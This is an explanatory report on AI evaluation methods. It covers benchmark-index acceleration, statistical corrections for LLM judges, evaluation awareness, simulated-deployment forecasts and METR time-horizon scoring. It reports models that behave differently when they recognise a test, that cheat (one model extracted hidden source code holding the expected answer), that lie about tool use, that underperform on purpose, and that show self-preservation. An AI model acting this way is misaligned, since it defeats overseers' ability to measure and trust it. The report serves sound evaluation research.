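Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best systems gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes detecting sudden accelerations as one use of the method. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it and a change in slope means progress has sped up or slowed down.

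A critic of the index objects that the data don't determine the size of a point. If an analyst doubles every distance above 130 and changes the shape of each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score stays the same, but progress above 130 looks twice as fast. The spacing comes from the assumption that all the curves are logistic. This objection is fairly weak on its own, because the curves would all need a bend at about the level the best systems had reached in April 2024 to make a steady trend appear to accelerate suddenly. The critic accepts that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would leave the broad trend much the same.

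The mix of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, around when developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose general skill rises by 8 points a year throughout, while reasoning skill rises at the same rate until 2024 and by 22 points a year afterwards. If the early benchmarks measure only general skill and the later ones measure both equally, the index rises by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 15 afterwards. The gain in reasoning is real, but an index of general skill alone would show no acceleration. The critic also found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

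Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index based only on maths. Separate linear trends for reasoning models and other models fit these three measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons beginning in October 2024, compared with 90% in the ECI.

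The critic replies that these measures may share the same distortion. Most of the maths benchmarks date from 2024 or later. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate systems more sharply, and its trend steepens at about the point where the best systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. A test mix tilted towards reasoning would also produce the separate trend for reasoning models, so that trend doesn't rule out distortion.

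The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Near WeirdML's midpoint, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points, so a change from 8 to 15 ECI points a year should raise the yearly gain on WeirdML from about 16 to 30 percentage points. That increase would be visible with enough systems, but a single benchmark is noisy and covers only one kind of work.

Progress on the kinds of problems in recent benchmarks seems to have sped up. How much general capability sped up is less certain, and the 90% figure depends on the mix of tests. Adding a second dimension to the index would not settle this with the existing data. The best systems now score close to 100% on many older benchmarks, so those tests can't show how fast other skills have grown. Epoch AI or others would need to test systems from before and after 2024 on hard new benchmarks of skills that developers haven't concentrated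 on.

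## Correcting for the errors of automated judges

Nobody can write an answer key that covers every possible reply to a request for advice or for help with a crime, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge and count the answers it marks as correct or harmful. For a judge that flags harmful answers, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag. An evaluator who knows both rates can correct the count, but both can vary with the model being evaluated.

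### From the judge's count to the true rate

Let θ be the true rate of harmful answers, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful answers and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so the total share it flags is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

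Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 answers as harmful. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. At that rate, the judge would flag 1,125 of the 1,250 harmful answers and 875 of the 8,750 harmless ones, which adds up to the 2,000 flags observed. But if the judge's specificity on this model is 0.85, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. At a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

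Sensitivity matters much less here because there are seven times as many harmless answers as harmful ones. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85, with specificity at 0.90, raises the corrected rate only from 12.5% to 13.3%.

### Youden's J

The denominator of the formula is known as Youden's J:

J = Se + Sp − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. When the true rate rises by one percentage point, the flagged share rises by J points. The correction reverses this by dividing by J, which also magnifies any error in the flagged share. An error of one point becomes 1.25 points if J is 0.8, 3.3 points if J is 0.3, and 10 points if J is 0.1.

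A judge can have a low J and still agree with people most of the time. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 95% of them, but its J is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

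Evaluators usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller sample of answers that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 175 harmless and 25 harmful ones, the 95% interval in the example is 12.5% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. The 10,000 judged answers contribute about 3% of the variance, so judging a million more would barely narrow the interval.

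### Using labels from the model under test

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects a judge's results without estimates of its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers from the model under test. The evaluator measures how far the judge's average score exceeds the human average on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's average over all the answers.

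Suppose people label 600 of the answers and find 40 harmful, while the judge flags 120 of the same 600. The judge has overcounted by 13.3 percentage points, and subtracting this from its rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of 6.7%. If people had found 75 harmful, the corrected rate would have been 12.5%. The evaluator gets the right rate in both cases without knowing that the judge's specificity differs between them.

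A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

θ = harmful share in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. When the judge's J is near zero, the best λ is also near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels and does not become unstable.

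*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variances of these methods. The table shows the results of applying the paper's formulas to the 20% example, with both accuracies at 0.90 and human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers.

| Method | 95% interval around 12.5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.3 points |
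| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than an estimate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes for the better of two answers. On another benchmark, however, the estimate using one judge was better than the estimate from human labels alone.

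*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harmful rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range based on the human labels. This resembles the limits that psychologists put on the lapse rate, and is a cruder alternative to giving a bias parameter a prior. The restriction reduces variance but introduces bias if the true error rate lies outside the range. In the paper's tests, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence.

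### What each correction assumes

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator despite its higher variance, because it still works when the proportion of harmful answers differs between the calibration and test sets. It requires only that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless answers are each the same in both sets.

Suppose humans labeled answers from an older model, half of which were harmful, and the judge flags 20% of the new model's answers as harmful. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 on both models, its false alarms and misses cancel on the older model, so prediction-powered inference would make no correction and estimate the new model's rate at 20%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would correctly give 12.5%. But if the judge's specificity is 0.85 on the new model, the Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 12.5%, but the true rate would be 6.7%.

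In simulations that met their assumption, Lee and colleagues' corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw count almost never did. They also tested the method on six models from Chatbot Arena, where the corrected intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. However, they split the labelled answers randomly into calibration and test sets, which makes the assumption easy to meet. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the length, style or prompt type of the answers affects the judge differently in the two sets.

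Such failures are likely because a judge's accuracy can depend on the answers it grades. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were about 96% accurate overall but only about 62% to 70% accurate on ambiguous answers. A judge will therefore be less accurate on a model that gives more ambiguous answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that even equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose two models each give 10 harmful answers in 100, and the judge makes 10 mistakes on each model. If the mistakes are all false alarms for the first model, but five false alarms and five misses for the second, the reported rates of harmful answers are 20% and 10%.

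The error rates can also change with the prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist and counted unsupported claims with an automatic scorer. The scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. With only 48 answers per condition, these differences could be due to chance, but a comparison on 300 matched cases gave stronger evidence. The scorer counted 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. When a separate language model labelled the same answers, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

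Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification and have studied it since the 1950s. In another comparison, Crayton corrected each prompt's results separately with the Rogan–Gladen method, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to be useful. He recommends labelling matched answers under both prompts instead, when that is affordable.

### When a shared correction is worse than none

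Labelling answers from every new model is expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what this does to comparisons between two models. The judge now looks for correct answers, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts. If models A and B share the same estimated error rates, the corrected difference in accuracy simplifies to

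θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

Fiedler simulated two models, A and B, with B truly 5 points more accurate. He first varied the overall level of the judge's J while keeping it 0.05 higher for B than for A. The shared correction's confidence intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and its bias grew as J fell. PPI++, which used labeled outputs from both models, had close to 95% coverage at every level of J.

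He then fixed J at 0.3 for A and gradually raised it for B. When J was equal for both, the raw counts were already biased because the judge was so poor. The bias of the shared correction grew as the gap widened. At a gap of 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw counts.

For example, suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 75%, a true difference of 5 points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on A's answers and 0.80 on B's, it accepts 56% of A's answers and 65% of B's. The raw difference is therefore 9 points, which is 4 too many. Dividing it by model A's J of 0.3 gives 30 points, which is 25 too many.

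For a single model, borrowed error rates produce a bias of

[θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp] / J

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the judge's true rates on this model minus the borrowed ones, and J is the borrowed value. In the harmful-answer example, ΔSp is −0.05, θ is 0.067 and J is 0.8. The bias is 5.8 points, which is exactly the difference between 12.5% and 6.7%.

### A confident estimate with the wrong sign

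Fiedler also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracies. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. He used a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

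On biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so the true difference was +4.8 points. The table gives the estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
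| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw counts favoured the wrong model because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also accepted most of both models' incorrect solutions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, and the interval for Gemma 3 included zero.

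The shared correction could not have fixed the sign, because it divides the raw difference by a single positive number and so can only enlarge it. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, which is even further from the true difference. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided a confident error, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. The cause seems to be the choice of calibration questions. The reported error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered about 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen about 163, a lead of 12.6 percentage points. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so it largely reproduced that lead.

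### What the diagnostics catch and miss

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and ΔJ, the difference between them, with confidence intervals. An evaluator who did this would have seen a problem with the biology comparison, because Gemma 3's J was close to zero and the interval for ΔJ was well away from zero for both judges. But checking ΔJ requires some labels from every model, which reduces the savings in labeling that made shared calibration attractive.

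The diagnostics gave much less warning on maths. J was moderate for both models (0.40 to 0.67), and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. A small bias is enough to produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied, and these models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

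ΔJ can also miss changes in sensitivity and specificity that offset each other. If the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 on a new model while its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, J remains 0.80. But a flagged share of 20% now corresponds to a true rate of 6.25% instead of 12.5%. Similarly, on the engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2 points. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, which would expose this problem.

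J and ΔJ both come from the calibration set, so they cannot show whether the calibration answers differ from the test answers. Fiedler notes that this limitation applies even to labels from the model under test. The same problem arises when an evaluator calibrates a judge on test conversations and then uses it to forecast behaviour after release.

An impossible result may reveal a large mismatch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe-answer rates of 11.08% on ordinary prompts and 18.65% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also reports that its automated evaluation missed 16.4% of violations and had a false-alarm rate of 37.9%. But a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of 37.9%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the 11.08% gives −59%,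 so these error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole.

Smaller mismatches leave no such clue. If the false-alarm rate were 8% in the calibration set but 3% on the benchmark, the same formula would turn 11.08% into a plausible 4%, when the correct answer would be 10%.

All these methods also treat the human labels as the truth. If the true rate of harmful answers is 12.5% and people overlook one in five of them, prediction-powered inference will converge on 10% as they label more answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a check on 84 answers where an automated evaluator and a human labeller disagreed about whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Reviewers relabelled them without seeing either verdict. They sided with the evaluator on 16 of its 74 apparent misses and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms, so about a fifth of its apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels.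 Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal answers that both labelled wrongly, so people should also relabel a random sample of the answers on which the two agreed.

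## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Even a judge that never made a mistake could label only the answers it received, and evaluators usually collect those answers in a test. Readers then treat the resulting safety rate as a forecast of how the system will behave with real users. This assumes that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. With a correction term g for the gap, the relation is

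rate in use = rate under test + g

Part of the gap arises because real users' requests differ from those in the test, which is the task-mix problem from the two-type example. The rest arises if the system answers the same request differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test data contain no answers from real use, so collecting more of them can't determine g.

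### How much the framing changes the answers

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran eight experiments on 37 open-weight models. They measure the gap as

|S₁ − S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the values of a safety metric under two versions of a prompt that mean the same but differ in how much they resemble a test. The absolute value hides the direction, so they also report signed differences.

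In one experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different sentences of context added. These are the average shares of requests they complied with:

| Context | Compliance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| The situation is real | 12.2% | −5.8 points |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | −4.8 points |

The models were more cautious when told that the situation was real or that someone was grading them. An evaluator would find a gap of 5.8 points between the plain request and the "real" one, but only one point between the "graded" request and the "real" one. Neither figure is clearly the right value for g, since real users rarely say that their situation is real.

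Compliance changed much more in individual models than on average. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points, and the "real" and "graded" framings lowered compliance by up to 44 points. With a language model as judge, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed significant effects, compared with one when a keyword search was used instead. On harmless prompts, which served as a control, the average gap was 0.14 points.

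### Why one awareness score can't supply the correction

Nayan and colleagues found that awareness was not a single quantity and had no stable relation to behaviour. Setting g in proportion to each model's measured awareness would require both.

They first asked each model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Much of this ability depended on format. When they used prompts in which a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question, the best score was 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

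The information was still present inside the models. On another task, rewording the prompts cut the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in six models and checkpoints, where how well the activations separated tests from real use did not reliably predict whether a model would mention the test in its reasoning.

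Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across the models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to change their compliance less with the framing (correlation −0.79). A correction proportional to detection would therefore have tended to be largest for the models that needed the least correction.

With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, a correlation weaker than about 0.33 would not be statistically significant, so some of the other measures may be moderately related. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11% of the variation, which is too little to correct a safety rate.

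### What the model infers about the test

Two models can both recognise a test and draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful prompts that produced the most awareness of being tested. They then used another model to sort the reasoning text by its description of what the user was testing.

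| What the reasoning text mentions | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as refusing | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

If an intervention removed all mentions of capability tests, and those answers then had the same refusal rate as answers that mention no test, the overall refusal rate would fall by 0.8 points. Removing all mentions of safety tests instead would lower it by 4.9 points. In both cases, awareness would drop by 10 to 11 points. This calculation is only a rough guide because different prompts produce different kinds of awareness, so some of the difference in refusals comes from the prompts.

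To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted one of two kinds of sentence into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. In the main comparison, compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between the two kinds. They write in their discussion that the capability sentences led to fewer refusals, but report the opposite in one paragraph of their results.

The most direct evidence on g comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether coding agents respect warnings. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual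 worry, that awareness inflates measured safety. Researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute did find such inflation in open-weight models, according to a summary by Bharadwaj.

The agents' inferences about the purpose of the test seem to explain the difference. Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly reasoned that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because an agent that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling agents only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, while prompts that named the right or wrong objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

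Since the gap varied by 27 points between models, two models with equal test scores could behave quite differently in use. But the test was still of some use for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. The test cases matched real cases only approximately.

### Suppressing awareness and measuring again

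A developer with access to a model's internals can try to estimate g by altering the model's activations. She first records the activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other describing real use. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives a direction associated with tests. She then repeats the safety evaluation while subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations, a technique called steering. If steering changes only the model's awareness of being tested, the change in the rate estimates the part of g that comes from that awareness.

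Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, and the model became modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This result comes from the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest, in which case the increase is a reasonable estimate of g. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, and the same suspicion would protect real users. The steering would then have disabled a working safeguard, and g could be zero. A developer could distinguish these explanations by applying the same steering to requests from real use. If cooperation with misuse rises there too, the suspicion was also protecting people outside tests.

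Other results also cast doubt on the precision of steering. Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier work in which the directions for awareness overlapped with directions for the user's intent, and unrelated directions worked as well as dedicated ones. The problem isn't universal, since Nayan and colleagues found that random directions had no effect in one model with 8 billion parameters. But steering that model away from awareness lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and steering it towards awareness raised the rate by the same amount. An evaluator would expect the reverse if awareness made the model cautious.

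Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can also fail to reveal an effect that exists. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing this awareness in a Llama model hardly changed its self-preservation score. But only 0.8% of the model's answers contained words that indicate awareness, so there was little to suppress. Steering the model towards awareness raised that share to 5.2% and cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9%.

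Changing the prompt is simpler, but the effect depends on the wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it registers a test. Saying in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation removed the marker almost entirely, while saying that it was a deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed system can still be under test.

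### What 2026 system cards report

System cards now usually report how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading, not all of which appeared in the model's written reasoning. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

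A figure for prevalence limits g only loosely. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If awareness made no difference in the other 57%, the rate without awareness could be from 2% to 45%.

An estimate of the effect can also go out of date with the next release. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a developer who carried the correction over from Fable 5.1 would have expected a drop of 4 percentage points, when the actual drop was 27.

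### Simulating a deployment

Another approach is to make the test resemble real use so closely that g becomes small. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes anonymised conversations with a model already in use, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate in real use. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

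Simulated conversations lack most of the cues that reveal a test. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation and 5.4% of those from real conversations. On three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The main trial covered 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

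| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across GPT-5.4 and retrospective forecasts for two earlier models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

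The registered test compared the forecasts with this no-change assumption by how probable each made the observed counts. The forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Relative to the assumption, they did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and best on lying about tools. The team had first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was and gave a p-value of 0.20.

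The forecasts were more useful when rates had changed, beating the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. OpenAI's usual test prompts cover only some of the categories. In those categories, predictions from the test prompts were right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

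The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was that the behaviour would become much rarer, but its rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

### Separating the environment from the prompts

After a release, the developer can find out why a forecast missed. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2. Once people are using GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues run the simulation again with GPT-5.4 replying to prompts from its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

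actual / forecast = (actual / re-run) × (re-run / forecast)

The re-run and actual rates come from the same model and the same kind of prompts, so the ratio actual / re-run measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance in how its tools respond. The re-run and forecast rates share a model and a simulated environment, so the ratio re-run / forecast measures the effect of the change in prompts.

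The environment caused most of the largest errors. The change in prompts never accounted for more than a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of 8 in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one used for real traffic, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The two factors can also cancel out. If the environment halves the measured rate and the old prompts double it, the forecast is right, and fixing only the environment would make it wrong by a factor of two.

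The environment factor from one model can be used to correct the forecast for the next. For example, the simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 56.0, a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by this factor gives 54.4, which is closer to the actual 63.4. But across all nine categories of disallowed content, the same adjustment reduces the typical error only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. Four forecasts improve, four get worse and one stays the same. So the environment factor does not seem very stable from one model to the next, and a developer who fixes the simulation has to estimate it again.

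No correction factor can account for behaviour that never appears in the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

Agents that edit files or query databases are harder to simulate because their next step depends on how those systems respond. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses, giving it the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulator lacked this material, the figure was 11.6%. Outside researchers don't have recent private conversations to start from. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor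 of 2.44.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Behaviour under test can distort measures of capability as well as safety. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

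| Scoring of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. By comparison, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable choices of curve.

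A better curve can't settle the matter because the scoring decides what data the curve has to fit. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a ten-hour task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Let q be the chance that it would have solved the task honestly in a run where it cheated. The success rate is then

(2 + 3q) / 8

Scoring cheating as failure sets q to 0 and gives 25%. Scoring it as success sets q to 1 and gives 62.5%. Discarding the three runs gives 40% and amounts to assuming that q equals the honest success rate. That assumption is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, or mainly on tasks with an exploitable flaw. Cross-validation compares a curve's predictions with the recorded successes and failures, so it can't show which way of scoring the cheating runs is right.

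So q is a bias parameter like those in epidemiology. An evaluator could learn about it by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. METR believes prompt wording affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading systems.

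### Margins for capability that a test doesn't draw out

Even an honest result can be too low if the evaluator gives the system poor tools or instructions, or too little computing time. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a system's full ability elicitation. METR, for example, tries out different software setups on a small set of tasks first, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough budget. When a decision depends on whether a capability is below some limit, the evaluator can add a safety margin for whatever elicitation missed:

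capability = measured capability + margin

Past improvements give some idea of how large the margin should be. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Because these techniques already existed, their gains are only a guide to what someone might find next.

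An evaluator can also plant a hidden capability in a model and see whether her methods recover it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples often restored the performance without the password. This is some evidence that training a model on the task leaves a smaller gap between measured and actual ability than prompting alone, though a model that deliberately hid an ability might respond differently. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats deliberate underperformance as possible, whether a person instructs the model to do it or the model does it unprompted.

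The margin also has to cover progress until the next evaluation. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and it applied that conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is about twice the central estimate, an increase that would take between four and five months if the horizon doubled every four months.

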